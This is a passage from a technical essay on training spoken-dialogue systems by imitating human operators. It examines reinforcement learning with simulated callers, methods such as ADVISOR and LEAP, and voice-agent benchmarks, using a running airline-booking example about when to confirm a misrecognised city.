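But the designer has to supply more than the penalty for confirming. Vuorio and colleagues limit rewards in the tiger problem to between −100 and 10, a range they call arbitrary but meant to reflect how bad failure is. In the airline example, the designer would similarly have to decide that a wrong booking loses 20 points. The experiments also gave the agent a list of the situations in which it could explore and the correct formula for updating its beliefs. A real system would need a model of how callers answer confirmations, which the operators' recordings don't contain.

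A bad estimate can remove the whole benefit. If the designer's average for a confirmation is 8 points, the machine books at once at 0.80, just as the clone did. Adding more calls handled by operators who hear the caller would not correct the error, no matter how many were added.

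## Correcting an imitated policy with rewards and simulated callers

Once an engineer has assigned numerical rewards to a right booking, a wrong booking and a confirmation, the system can also learn a good policy by practice. This usually takes two stages. The engineer first trains the system to imitate recorded operators, so that it can hold a passable conversation. The system then talks to callers and improves by reinforcement learning.

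Practising on real callers is costly because the system has to try bad actions as well as good ones. In the Boston-Austin example, suppose the system picks at random between booking Boston, booking Austin and confirming on a tenth of its calls. On one call in 30 it then books the city the recogniser didn't return, and four in five of those callers get a ticket to the wrong place. Most teams therefore start with simulated callers. A simulated call goes roughly like this:

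1. A program draws a goal, such as a flight to Austin.
2. A model of callers turns the goal and the system's last action into words or a dialogue act.
3. An error model, a program that makes the kinds of mistakes a recogniser makes, corrupts the result and attaches a confidence score.
4. The system chooses an action from the corrupted version.
5. The program compares the outcome with the goal and gives the reward.

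The simulator has access to what the caller wanted, as an operator listening to the call does, but uses it only to calculate rewards. Training therefore doesn't push the system to act as if it had heard "Austin" when the recogniser returned "Boston". Booking at once earns 4 points on average and confirming earns 9, so the system can learn to confirm even though no operator in the recordings did.

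### Finding an action the clone never takes

The system has to try asking for confirmation before it can learn how much reward doing so brings. A policy trained to imitate operators who could hear the caller gives confirmations a probability at or near zero. If the probability is exactly zero and the system samples only from its own policy, it will never try a confirmation and will always book immediately.

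Starting with a tiny probability of confirming is not much better than starting with zero. The simplest policy-gradient methods nudge the probabilities after each call, according to how well the chosen action did. With these methods, the time it takes to switch from booking to confirming is roughly inversely proportional to the starting probability of confirming. A clone that starts at 0.001 needs about ten times as long as one that starts at 0.01, and hundreds of times as long as an untrained system that starts with all three actions equally likely.

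Making the system occasionally act at random solves the problem for a single decision. If it does so on a tenth of calls, 1,000 simulated calls will include about 33 confirmations, which is plenty to learn that confirming earns 9 points.

Learning to confirm is harder when asking helps only if the system also handles the answer well. Operators who never confirm leave no examples of a caller replying "No, Austin". If the clone asks and then books Boston whatever the caller says, the call earns 4 − 1 = 3 points, less than booking without asking. After the first trials, the system might therefore stop confirming before it learns what to do with a "no".

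Weihs and colleagues argue that starting from a clone is strictly worse than starting from scratch in the Poisoned Doors game, where the only safe door needs a ten-digit code. The cloned agent must first unlearn its habit of opening the other doors and then find the code by luck. Dialogue designers are better off because they already know that confirmations exist and what a "no" means, so they can write a few example exchanges by hand and add them to the recordings before cloning.

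### A first policy from a wizard who heard well

Williams and Young set out this method in 2003 in *Using Wizard-of-Oz simulations to bootstrap Reinforcement-Learning-based dialog management systems*, but carried out only the first stage. They used 166 dialogues in which a wizard gave driving directions in the UK. After removing turns about other matters, such as taking the caller's name, they listed 33 types of action the wizard took. They described each situation by which details the caller had given, whether the wizard had confirmed them, and what had happened in the last few turns.

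This description allows about 10³³ different situations, and 46% of the turns the researchers analysed were in situations that occurred only once. A decision tree still predicted the wizard's exact action in 72.9% of turns, compared with 53.9% for the researchers' 30 handwritten rules. (Their text gives 58.4% for the rules, but that figure counts only the type of action, which the tree predicted in 79.1% of turns.) They left learning from rewards to future work.

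The wizard could hear the callers, and Williams and Young list this "perfect-hearing wizard" among the limitations of their method because it takes little or no account of recognition errors. Moore and Browning (1992), in *Results of an Exercise to Collect 'Genuine' Spoken Enquiries Using WOZ Techniques*, describe how the recordings began. An operator in a soundproof booth took telephone calls, typed each query into a route planner, and answered through a device that made the voice sound robotic. Their paper covers only 66 calls, some of them to an undisguised operator, so a large part of the corpus presumably comes from later sessions.

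Yet when posing as a machine, this wizard usually confirmed to callers what the system had understood. The same operator did this less often when answering as a person, because there was less need. These confirmations had little to do with doubt, so a clone can't learn from them when to confirm. But it would at least start with a reasonable probability of confirming, and practice with rewards could then teach it when a confirmation is worthwhile. A hearing wizard who imitates a cautious machine may therefore be more useful for the two-stage recipe than an ordinary call-centre agent.

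### Both stages, for a music player

Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, completed both stages. They started from recordings that Rieser and colleagues had made of people, called wizards, acting as the music player in a car. The wizards read typed transcripts with some words deleted. Kruijff-Korbayová, Becker and colleagues (2006), in *The SAMMIE Corpus of Multimodal Dialogues with an MP3 Player*, confirm that the wizards couldn't hear the drivers, although wizards and users could hear each other in an earlier pilot. Dots replaced the deleted words, so a wizard could see where words were missing, which a recogniser's output doesn't normally show.

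The system had to decide when to stop asking for details and present the songs it had found, and whether to read them aloud or list them on the screen. Long lists distract drivers, but every extra question makes the dialogue longer.

For comparison, Rieser and Lemon built a supervised copy of the average wizard from 177 recorded presentations by six wizards. The choice between voice and screen was easy to predict. The copy reads out up to three songs and puts four or more on the screen. No model did better than guessing at predicting when a wizard would present results. The copy therefore presents results at random, 48% of the time, and otherwise follows hand-written rules.

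The researchers also built the simulator from the recordings. It treats 30% of what users say as misunderstood and 4% as not understood at all. A simulated user rejects 30% of the system's confirmations, and any detail the system leaves unconfirmed has a 30% chance of being wrong. The researchers trained the policy on about 20,000 dialogues with one simulated user and tested it on another that stayed closer to the recorded behaviour.

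The reward came from questionnaires in which users of the wizards had rated how easy the task was. Rieser and Lemon fitted a formula that predicts this rating:

reward = −20.2 × number of turns + 11.8 × task completion + 8.7 × presentation score

The formula explains only about 14% of the variation in the ratings. The presentation score comes from two further curves fitted to users' opinions of the displays. For lists on the screen, the score is highest at about 15 songs and falls with the square of the distance from that number. For songs read aloud, the score is negative for four or more songs.

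| | Copy of the average wizard | Policy learned from rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, simulated users | −1,741.3 | 44.06 |
| Average reward, real users | −628.2 | 37.62 |
| Turns, simulated users | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Turns, real users | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Songs shown on screen, simulated users | 61.4 | 11.2 |
| Songs shown on screen, real users | 52.2 | 8.7 |

Rieser and Lemon summarise this as 50 times more reward in simulation and almost 18 times more with real users. Dividing the difference between the two policies' rewards by the learned policy's reward gives 17.7 for real users, but about 40, not 50, for simulated users. Neither ratio means much, because the imitated policy's reward is negative and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 2,000 points to every simulated dialogue would not change the difference between the policies, but their rewards would become 2,044 and 259,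 a ratio of about eight.

Most of the difference comes from long lists. In one reprinted simulated dialogue, the copy scored −18,701, almost entirely because it once displayed 142 songs. The curve gave that list a presentation score of −2,151, although it was based on ratings on a five-point scale. The learned policy's shorter dialogues account for only about 51 points of its 1,785-point lead in simulation and 16 points of its 666-point lead with real users.

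The real users' ratings are a better guide to the improvement. Seventeen people each did 12 tasks, six with each system. On a seven-point scale, they rated the ease of the task at 5.51 with the learned policy and 4.78 with the copy, and their willingness to use the system again at 4.68 and 3.86. That's a clear improvement, but a hand-written rule against showing more than 15 songs might have achieved much of it.

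### Poor hearing or poor wizards

Differences between what the wizards and the machine perceived can explain hardly any of this gain. The wizards read text, and both they and the copy had the number of songs found, which determines the length of a list. The wizards showed too many songs. *Learning Effective Multimodal Dialogue Strategies from Wizard-of-Oz data* (Rieser and Lemon, 2008) gives an example in which a wizard put 1,711 items on a driver's screen. The real users in the final test also typed their requests, so the learned policy can't have done better by coping with misheard speech.

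A separate weakness is that the copy chooses at random when to present results. The wizards may have had good reasons for their timing, such as something in the wording of a request, that the researchers' 16 features and 177 examples didn't capture. Or they may have had no consistent strategy. Either way, the copy behaves like none of the six wizards, and part of the learned policy's advantage comes from being compared with random timing.

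The 2008 paper also compares users' ratings with those of the original wizards. On a normalized scale from 0 to 1, the average rating for ease was 0.53 for the wizards, 0.63 for the copy and 0.79 for the learned policy. But the wizards held slow spoken conversations in German, while the final test used typed English, so several things changed besides the strategy.

Rieser and Lemon provide good evidence that rewards can improve on mediocre demonstrators, but this is a different problem from the imitation gap. When operators hear more than the machine does, rewards should instead improve confirmations and repair, and a test of this must include recognition errors.

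### Practising with recognition errors

Two Amazon studies include such errors. Both trained a policy for MovieBot, a voice assistant that answers questions about films. Neither started from an imitated policy, so they show what a policy can learn from practice without demonstrations.

In the first study, *Learning Robust Dialog Policies in Noisy Environments* (2017), Fazel-Zarandi, Casale and colleagues had a program speak the simulated user's requests in a synthetic voice. They added noise until the assistant's recogniser made as many errors as it did with real users. The system could answer the request as recognised, ask the user to confirm it or ask for more information. It gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 12 for a wrong one, 3 for asking for confirmation and 6 for asking for more information.

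The learned policies asked fewer questions than a rule with fixed confidence thresholds, and saved about two turns per dialogue. They gave wrong answers about as often, at 5.0% and 7.2% for two learning methods compared with 6.2% for the rule. So rewards were enough to teach the system when to ask, at least in the simulator where it trained.

How well this works elsewhere depends on the error model. *Investigation of Error Simulation Techniques for Learning Dialog Policies* (Fazel-Zarandi, Tiwari and colleagues, 2019) describes adding errors to the audio, the speech sounds, the words or the interpreted request. It compares noisy audio with a word-level method, which learns from transcribed calls what the recogniser tends to write in place of each word or phrase.

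The word-level and noisy-audio methods both came within about 10% of the real word error rate, but missing words made up 58% of the noisy-audio errors, compared with 33% for the real recogniser and 31% for the word-level method. Both methods also caused too many wrong interpretations. Relative to correct text, real recognition errors raised the rate of wrong interpretations by 47%, word-level errors by 66% and noisy audio by 72%.

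A word-level method has no audio for the recogniser to score, so it has to simulate the confidence score. An earlier method drew the score at random from those of correct or incorrect transcripts, and its scores correlated weakly with the real ones, at 0.38. The new study predicted the score from the particular words the recogniser got right and wrong, which raised the correlation to between 0.74 and 0.78. This matters because the policy relies mainly on the score when deciding whether to ask.

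In tests with a simulated user and real recogniser output, a policy trained on word-level errors and one trained on noisy audio both succeeded more often than one that never asked questions. The first caught 51% of the misrecognised requests and the second caught 41%, though the first also asked more questions. Sixteen colleagues tried both and gave them the same average rating, 3.09 out of 5. They didn't try the policy that never asked questions, so we don't know whether people liked the questions.

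### Copying only where copying works

Running the two stages in sequence treats every decision the same way, even though some, such as asking for a travel date, are safe to copy. ADVISOR, the method that solved Poisoned Doors, separates these cases during training. At each situation it minimises

w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reward loss

The imitation loss is the one that behaviour cloning uses, and the reward loss is whatever an ordinary reinforcement-learning method minimises. The weight w lies between 0 and 1. To set it, Weihs and colleagues train a second clone, by imitation alone, on what the student can observe. They then measure the distance d between the teacher's choice and the second clone's probabilities:

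w = exp(−α × d)

The designer chooses the number α. With the distance used in the experiments, and a teacher who always takes one definite action, the weight is the probability the second clone gives to that action, raised to the power α.

Suppose α is 10. Every operator asks for a travel date, so the second clone gives that question a probability of 1. The weight is then also 1, and the system copies the question. When the recogniser returns "Boston" and the operator books Boston, the weight is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If the operator books Austin instead, the weight is 0.2¹⁰, which is nearly zero. The system therefore learns from rewards how to handle the city. If α were 1, the weight for booking Boston would be 0.8, and the system would still mostly imitate the operator.

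As with other measures of the clone's uncertainty, the weight is also low when operators merely have different habits. The system then has to learn from rewards what it could have learned from the recordings, which wastes practice but does little other harm.

ADVISOR also helped in more realistic tasks. In one, an agent had to reach a given point in a simulated home using only its camera view. ADVISOR succeeded in 88.2% of attempts, compared with 79.0% for rewards alone, 76.7% for imitation alone and 78.2% for a fixed mixture. In another, the agent had to find a type of object. ADVISOR led rewards alone early in training, by 22.7% to 11.1%, but ended slightly behind, with 29.9% to 31.6%. Weihs and colleagues didn't test ADVISOR on language, and say it needs further work there.

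### A teacher who holds back

Another approach is to change the teacher. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, propose this for agents built on large language models. They regard reinforcement learning as impractical for such agents, because an agent writes out its reasoning before each action and there is no limit to what it might write. Their method, LEAP, works as follows:

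1. The student, a language model trained on some initial demonstrations, attempts a task.
2. A teacher, also a language model, reads the attempt and receives extra information, such as where a missing object is.
3. The teacher writes better reasoning and a better action for steps in attempts that failed. Its instructions tell it to use the extra information without revealing it.
4. The researchers train the student on these corrections and repeat the process.

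In one example, a student searches drawer by drawer for a mobile phone. The teacher knows that the phone is on desk 1, but writes that phones are often on desks, so searching desks first makes sense. The student can apply that advice in another house.

Choudhury and Sodhi measure how far a teacher is from anything the student could do. Their realisability gap is

ε = the largest value, over all policies, of the average of Σ | teacher(a | s) − best(a | h) |

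The sum runs over the actions a. Here s is the full situation including the hidden part, h is what the student has observed, and "best" is the best policy that uses only h. The average is over the situations that each policy leads to. They then prove that at least one of the students produced during training satisfies

student's average reward ≥ teacher's average reward − H × (ε + γ)

where H reflects how hard it is to recover from a departure from the teacher's behaviour, and γ shrinks as the rounds of training continue.

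In the airline example, a teacher hears the caller and always books the right city, while the best policy for the machine always confirms. The two never choose the same first action, so ε is 2, the largest possible value. If we treat the call as one decision, ignore γ and set H to the 30 points between a right and a wrong booking, the guarantee is 10 − 60 = −50 points. This is useless because even booking the wrong city every time earns −20. A teacher who confirms earns 9 and has a gap of 0, so the guarantee is 9.

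On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text, LEAP raised the success rate of a student with 8 billion parameters from 65.7% to 91.8% on unfamiliar tasks. GPT-4o, the teacher, succeeded on 65.7% without the extra information. The student also improved from 29.4 to 61.8 points in an online shopping test, and a larger student improved from 60.3% to 71.8% on tasks involving computer commands.

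The most relevant experiment compared five teachers, each using the hidden information more freely than the last. The student succeeded in 73.1% of tasks after one round with the most cautious teacher, and in about 91% after one with the middle teacher. After a round with the most open teacher, whose reasoning revealed the hidden facts, it succeeded in 5.2%, far below where it had started. Dai and colleagues' image models showed a milder form of this damage, zooming in less often after such training.

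A voice system could learn from a teacher who has the correct transcript. The teacher could write that Austin and Boston sound alike, so the system should check, but shouldn't write "the caller wants Austin". Even this wording isn't enough if the teacher recommends confirming only when the recogniser was wrong. The system can't tell those calls from the others, so if it samples its actions, it would confirm on a random 20% of calls and book the recognised city on the rest. It would earn an average of 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 points, instead of the 9 it would earn by always confirming.

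LEAP corrects only failed attempts, which could create this pattern because the failed calls are the ones the recogniser got wrong. To avoid it, the teacher has to give the same advice on all calls that give the machine the same input. The teacher can still use the correct transcripts of many calls to estimate how often the recogniser confuses the two cities.

### Errors in the simulator and the reward

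A system that learns by practice in a simulator will learn to overuse any action that the simulator makes look better than it is. For example, the simulated users in the 2017 MovieBot study always answer a confirmation with yes or no. Real callers are less helpful. In Williams and Young's dialogues with restricted wizards, they signalled at most about a fifth of misunderstandings.

Suppose simulated callers object to every wrong city. With the same penalties and recognition rates as before, "Okay, Boston. What day?" then earns about 9.1 points at a belief of 0.90, slightly more than the 9 for an explicit confirmation, so the system learns to use it. If real callers object only a fifth of the time, the same reply earns about 7.5 points, but this loss doesn't show up in the system's simulator score.

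Such mistakes are likely with recordings of operators who hear the caller, because the recordings contain few replies to confirmations, and a simulated caller has to be built from those replies. Even in Rieser and Lemon's wizard data, a quarter of the possible pairs of system action and user reply never occurred. One of their remedies was to add one to the count for every pair. If operators had never confirmed anything, this would make all four kinds of reply in their model equally likely, so a simulated caller would answer a confirmation with yes or no only a quarter of the time.

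Inaccurate error models can cause similar problems. If the simulated recogniser is right 98% of the time and the real one 80%, the system learns to book at once and earns 4 points per call on real calls, the same as the clone it was meant to improve on. Word-level methods also tend to draw new errors each time a caller repeats a word, which makes asking for a repeat seem more useful than it is. The simulated channel may have had the same effect on wizards.

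A simulator can also make a policy look worse than it is. Rieser and Lemon's copy of the average wizard needed 8.4 turns with simulated users but only 5.9 with people. The simulated users mostly answered whatever question the system asked, while people gave the most specific detail first or changed the subject when the dialogue was going badly. Rieser and Lemon also tested with a second simulated user, which catches some problems but can't reveal a mistake that both simulated users picked up from the same recordings.

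The reward needs as much care as the simulator. If a confirmation always resolves the uncertainty, the 2017 MovieBot rewards make confirming worthwhile when the system's belief in its answer is below about 0.86. In the 2019 study, a correct answer gained 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and a confirmation lost 0.33, which lowers the threshold to about 0.83. Either threshold may be sensible for questions about films. With the airline's costs, the right threshold is 0.967. A system trained on the film rewards would book a flight without confirming at a belief of 0.90, and one in ten of those bookings would be to the wrong city.

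## What remains of the gap when the machine gets the audio

Restricted wizards, inferred rewards and practice all assume that the machine works from a recogniser's text. Many newer voice systems take in the audio itself, and recognisers keep improving. These advances would remove the imitation gap without any of the three remedies if the machine could get everything from the audio that the operator got, and if the operator had used nothing else.

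Let x be the audio of the call so far and k anything else the operator knew, such as the customer's record. A clone trained on audio converges to

clone(a | x) = Σ P(k | x) · operator(a | x, k)

where the sum runs over everything the operator may have known. If k never affected what operators did, the sum disappears and the clone can match the operator. In the Boston-Austin example, it would then recognise "Boston" as reliably as the operator did, and it would be right to book at once. But the formula describes a model that has learned everything it can from x. A real model may receive the audio and make little use of it.

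### Adding sound to a dialogue policy

In *Audio Embeddings Help to Learn Better Dialogue Policies*, López Zorrilla, Torres and Cuayáhuitl tested whether a policy improves when it gets the caller's voice. They used DSTC2, a collection of 3,235 conversations in which people asked automated systems about restaurants. Their policy processes the text of the conversation with GPT-2, an early language model, and the audio of the caller's latest turn with Wav2Vec2, a network trained on speech. Wav2Vec2 produces an audio embedding, a list of numbers that can reflect tone and background noise as well as words. The policy uses both inputs to pick its next dialogue act, such as asking what food the caller wants. The baseline was the same policy without the embedding.

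Each policy first learned to predict what the recorded systems had done, then practised on 10,000 simulated dialogues. The simulated callers had no voices, so a program looked for a real recording with the required meaning. It preferred recordings from a similar point in a conversation and with a similar number of earlier repetitions, because people who have to repeat themselves tend to get annoyed and speak louder. The researchers tested the policies with recordings from a separate part of the collection. With the training method that earned the most, the average rewards were:

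| Text the policy received | Without audio | With audio |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser output | 114.7 | 119.8 |
| Correct transcripts | 166.5 | 179.3 |

Both improvements are statistically significant, but the first is small. Recognition errors lowered the reward by 51.8 points, and the audio recovered 5.1 of them, or about a tenth.

With recogniser output, adding the audio embedding raised the share of the system's information that fitted the caller's request only from 76.5% to 77.7%. The gain was small partly because the embedding could influence which dialogue act the policy chose, but not the names of foods and areas, which a separate program took from the text. If the recogniser garbled "Basque", the sound might have prompted the system to ask again, but it couldn't supply the word.

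In a related comparison, the policies with audio responded to noisy turns with more restaurant offers and fewer questions. López Zorrilla and colleagues suggest that these policies could probably detect the trouble and offered what they had. RoomLine's strategy of moving on worked similarly.

The experiment doesn't measure the imitation gap, because the recorded decisions came from automated systems. No operator with better hearing was involved.

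### What speech models take from a recording

Current speech models have had far more training, but they still differ widely in how much they get from a voice. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) put questions about recordings to 19 open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then replaced each recording with a synthetic voice reading the same words. A model that does better with the original must be using something besides the words, unless the gain comes from a general difference between natural and synthetic speech.

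On questions about patterns within a recording, such as which word the speaker stressed, the original recording raised Gemini's accuracy by 26.4 percentage points but the average open model's by only 3.1. On questions about the whole recording, such as the speaker's emotion or the number of speakers, Gemini gained 27.7 points and the average open model 9.8. Adding the recording to a written transcript gave similar results.

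The open models often contained the information but didn't use it. In Gemma-4 12B, a simple classifier attached to an early layer could tell which of two stretches of speech had the higher pitch 97.9% of the time, while the model's answers were right 49.4% of the time, about chance. Another test asked which word the speaker had drawn out, which can be a sign of hesitation. A classifier on the last layer scored 96.2% and the model scored 37.1%, with 25% expected by chance. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) also reports that audio models encode tone strongly at first but often don't use it later.

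Training can close much of this gap. Peng and colleagues trained small additions to two models on 219 hours of audio with questions about how it sounded. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B improved from 34.0% to 78.4% on stress, intonation and similar patterns, slightly above Gemini's 75.4%, and did no worse on questions about words. This is encouraging for an engineer whose clone ignores tone, because the model may already contain information about tone.

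A system that can answer questions about a caller's tone may still fail to act on it. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) gave four commercial voice systems calls in which the words and the voice called for different actions. In one, a caller authorised a transfer of $8,400 in a frightened voice, so the bank's agent should have passed the call to other staff. The systems approved the transfer in 19 of 20 calls. In another, an emergency dispatcher called back someone who was crying but insisted that nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call routinely every time.

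Yet three of the four systems reliably detected crying and fear when asked directly. Telling the systems not to rely on the words alone when the caller sounded distressed changed some decisions. They escalated 15 of the 20 transfer calls with the frightened caller, but still ended 19 of the 20 calls with the crying caller. The voices were synthetic and each system had only five calls per condition, but all five human listeners recognised the emotion in every clip.

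None of these systems had learned the task by copying operators. If experienced bank staff stop a transfer when the caller sounds frightened, training a model to copy them from the audio rewards using tone, because tone helps predict what the staff did. Text-only training can't teach this. Learning it from audio might still take many recordings, since frightened callers are rare.

Researchers have studied hesitation less than emotion. The closest test is Lin, Chen and colleagues' (2026) *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, which gives voice agents multi-step tasks using recordings of real people with five kinds of disfluency. Completing a task despite an "um" is a different skill from treating the "um" as a reason to check. An operator who hears "um, Friday, I think" may ask whether the caller wants to look at Saturday too, but a system could pass the test by getting the day right without asking.

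### From text to a noisy phone line

On whole tasks, voice systems that take audio directly still do worse than a model working in text. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging a product or changing a flight, and checked whether the final database was correct. GPT-5 completed 85% of them in text. The three voice systems completed 31 to 51% with clean speech, and 26 to 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions.

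The difference between 85% and 51% isn't all due to hearing, because the models also differed in how well they reasoned. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, completed only 54% in text. The effect of the audio is easier to see when the system stays the same and only the call changes, as in these results for the 114 retail tasks:

| Speech condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
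| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Interruptions and side remarks added | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All of these | 30% | 45% | 39% |

With this many tasks, differences of a few points could be chance, but xAI's system lost 18 points from accents, while Google's hardly lost any. So direct access to the audio doesn't guarantee that a system will understand an unfamiliar accent. Names and email addresses caused the most trouble, even when callers spelled them out. An agent that couldn't identify the customer couldn't do anything else.

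Audio input seems to help on average. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems that passed a recogniser's text to a language model and three that worked directly from speech. On clean audio, the best of each kind completed about 74% of tasks. A French accent combined with café noise lowered completion by an average of 19 points for the systems with a recogniser, and by no more than 5 for the others. The accent alone lowered completion by 10 points in the first group and caused no significant loss in the second.

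Recognition was probably a large part of the problem, though the systems also differed in other ways. Among the seven with a recogniser, those that transcribed names, codes and dates more accurately also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93. But one accent isn't enough to generalise from. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5, one of the systems that coped with the French accent, lost 11 points with the wider range of accents in τ-Voice.

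Scores have risen quickly since then. Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a post from the company behind the test, puts the best voice result at 30% in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, and credits the latest jump to a model that reasons before it acts. By December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed Phonic 1.1 at 82.8% and Gemini 4 Live at 75.0%. These figures don't exactly continue the earlier series, because the test now has a second version whose scores aren't comparable with those from the first, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. Still, voice agents now do well on tasks they failed a year ago.

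### When checking doesn't help

Voice agents still had difficulty getting a single detail exactly right in 2026. In Ray and Barres's (2026) *τ-Elicitation*, an agent calls a customer to collect one missing value, such as a name, a date or a medication. A text agent got all 200 values right. Four voice configurations got between 14 and 41% right in all three of the test's audio conditions: ordinary, noisy, and full of interruptions and restarts. They did best on dates, at 60%, and worst on medications, at 2%.

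The agents' first attempt at the value was wrong 42 to 69% of the time, so a clone that had learned from operators to accept what it heard would have done very badly. These agents did check, and two of them checked wrong values more often than right ones (about 65% against 50%). But none of them checked more with the voice it understood worst, whereas an operator who struggles with a caller's accent usually slows down.

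Checking also failed more often than the airline example assumes. When an agent checked a wrong value, the final value was right only 24 to 37% of the time, although the simulated callers spelled accurately and corrected mistakes. Agents often repeated the error or made up a new value. Suppose that the airline's system repairs only 30% of the errors it checks. At a belief of 0.80, confirming is then worth

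0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 21) = 4.8 points

instead of 9, which is hardly better than the 4 points for booking at once. The belief below which the system should confirm also falls, from 0.967 to about 0.89. A yes-or-no question about a city should be easier to handle than the spelling of a drug, so this is a pessimistic case. But it means that teaching a clone to ask is only half the job.

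When Ray and Barres told the agents exactly when to request a spelling, read it back, correct it and confirm it, the share of values the agents got right in all three conditions rose by 14 to 31 points. Calls also took 21 to 28 seconds longer.

### Learning from clean text

An engineer can also create the problem without using any recordings of speech. MultiWOZ, a widely used collection of task-oriented conversations, consists of typed dialogues in which one person plays the customer and another the assistant. Both read the same words, so a clone can in principle copy the assistant perfectly. The trouble starts when the engineer connects it to a recogniser. The clone treats the output o as if it were what the caller said:

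clone(a | o) = operator(a | u = o)

When the recogniser returns "Boston", this clone books Boston with probability 1. It earns 4 points at 80% accuracy, the same as the likeliest-action clone from the earlier example. Confirming whenever the top probability is below 0.967 would have helped that clone, but this one would never confirm under that rule because its top probability is always 1.

Transcripts of real calls can have the same effect. Suppose a company transcribes its old calls overnight with a slow recogniser that gets the city right 98% of the time, trains a clone on the transcripts, and then deploys the clone with a fast recogniser that is right 80% of the time. The clone gives the recognised city a probability of 0.98, which is above the threshold, so it books at once.

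Corrupting the training text with an error model, while keeping the operator's actions unchanged, can teach a clone how far to trust the recogniser but not when to ask. If the error model swaps the cities 20% of the time, the clone learns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. These reflect the right amount of doubt, but the clone also acquires the original imitation gap, because the operator chose each action after reading the correct words. If the clone samples its actions, it scores only 0.4 points, less than before the engineer added noise. It scores 9 with the rule about confirming, which supplies the decision to ask.

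Studies have measured how much recogniser errors reduce performance, but not how much training on those errors helps. Wang and colleagues' small language model lost about 7 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when given recogniser output. In López Zorrilla and colleagues' experiment, the policies without audio were trained and run on the same kind of text. Even so, 76.5% of the information they gave fitted the caller's request when they used recogniser output, against 93.8% with correct transcripts. Training on realistic errors evidently doesn't restore words that the recogniser lost. Neither study made the comparison an engineer would need, which is to train one policy on clean text and another on corrupted text, then test both on the same recogniser output.

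### ReIn and requests that are unclear in writing

If a clone can't recover from errors, it may be possible to add that ability without retraining it. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) tried this for text agents with a method called ReIn (Reasoning Inception). Before the agent replies, a second language model reads the conversation and checks it against a list of problems. If it finds one, it writes a recovery plan, which the program inserts into the agent's reasoning. The agent's parameters and standing instructions stay the same.

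The tests of ReIn used 98 customer-service tasks with faulty openings. In some, the customer's request was ambiguous, for example referring to "that one" without saying which, and the agent had to file an internal report and complete the task. In others, the customer asked for something the service didn't offer, and the agent had to hand over to a person.

Without ReIn, the agents almost never succeeded with ambiguous requests and succeeded with about 20% of unsupported ones. ReIn improved the results substantially with every model the researchers tried as the second reader. It also worked for related problems that weren't on the list and did better than adding the recovery instructions to the agent's prompt.

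The near-zero baseline makes the agents look worse than they were. Success required the internal report, which the agents' original instructions didn't mention, so an agent could clear up the ambiguity, complete the task and still fail. The plan also had to come with a tool the agent could use. When the plan was only for the agent to begin with "Sorry for the inconvenience", the success rate was 0%.

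These errors differ from misrecognition because the agent reads exactly what the simulated customer wrote, and the problem is visible in the words. If a caller says "Boston" and the transcript reads "Book a flight to Austin", nothing in the text looks wrong, and a second model that reads the same text has no more evidence of an error than the first. It would need the confidence score, the recognizer's other candidates or the audio. With those, a ReIn-style program could insert a plan to confirm the city whenever the belief is below 0.967. That would give a clone the one action its operators never demonstrated, but Kim and colleagues didn't test ReIn on speech.

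### What was on the operator's screen

A machine that gets the audio still lacks whatever the operator knew from other sources. Suppose an airline waives the change fee for customers whose last flight it cancelled. These customers make up 30% of callers and don't mention the cancellation, but operators see it on their screens, so they waive the fee for them and charge everyone else. A machine trained to imitate the operators from the audio alone learns to waive the fee with probability 0.3 for every caller. If it samples its actions, it treats 42% of callers wrongly (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3). If it always takes the most likely action, it charges everyone, which is wrong for 30%.

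The remedy is to log what the operator's screen showed and give the machine the same record. If the record opened automatically for the operator but the machine has to request it, the recordings contain no lookups, just as recordings of operators who heard the audio contain no confirmations. A machine trained to imitate the operator then has no example of requesting the record.

A general-purpose model can often work out that it should look something up, though not reliably. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents on calls to banks, insurers and other services. The agents' instructions leave out the detailed rules, so the agents have to decide when to search for them, and records can change during a call without notice. In another set of tasks, the agent has a complete map of a city and guides a pedestrian through it, but can't directly find out which way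 the person is facing. The best of five systems completed 49% of tasks overall. The test doesn't separate failed lookups from poor hearing or poor reasoning.

Companies train on contact-centre calls. Godambe and colleagues, for example, used them to improve a speech recogniser, which learns to transcribe what people said, not to imitate what the agent decided. The voice-agent tests described here show how well current systems cope with speech, but they don't measure the imitation gap, because none compares a system trained on contact-centre operators' decisions with one trained on the decisions of people who had only the machine's information.

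A company with its own recordings could estimate part of the remaining gap by repeating the earlier comparison of two clones. This time it would give audio to both clones and the customer record to only one, to see how much operators relied on the record.

Some of what an operator knows is never logged, such as a memory of speaking to the same caller yesterday or a colleague's remark that the Boston flight is about to be cancelled. Asking a second operator to respond to the recording, as Johnson and colleagues' method would require, doesn't reveal this knowledge either, because the second operator wasn't on yesterday's call.
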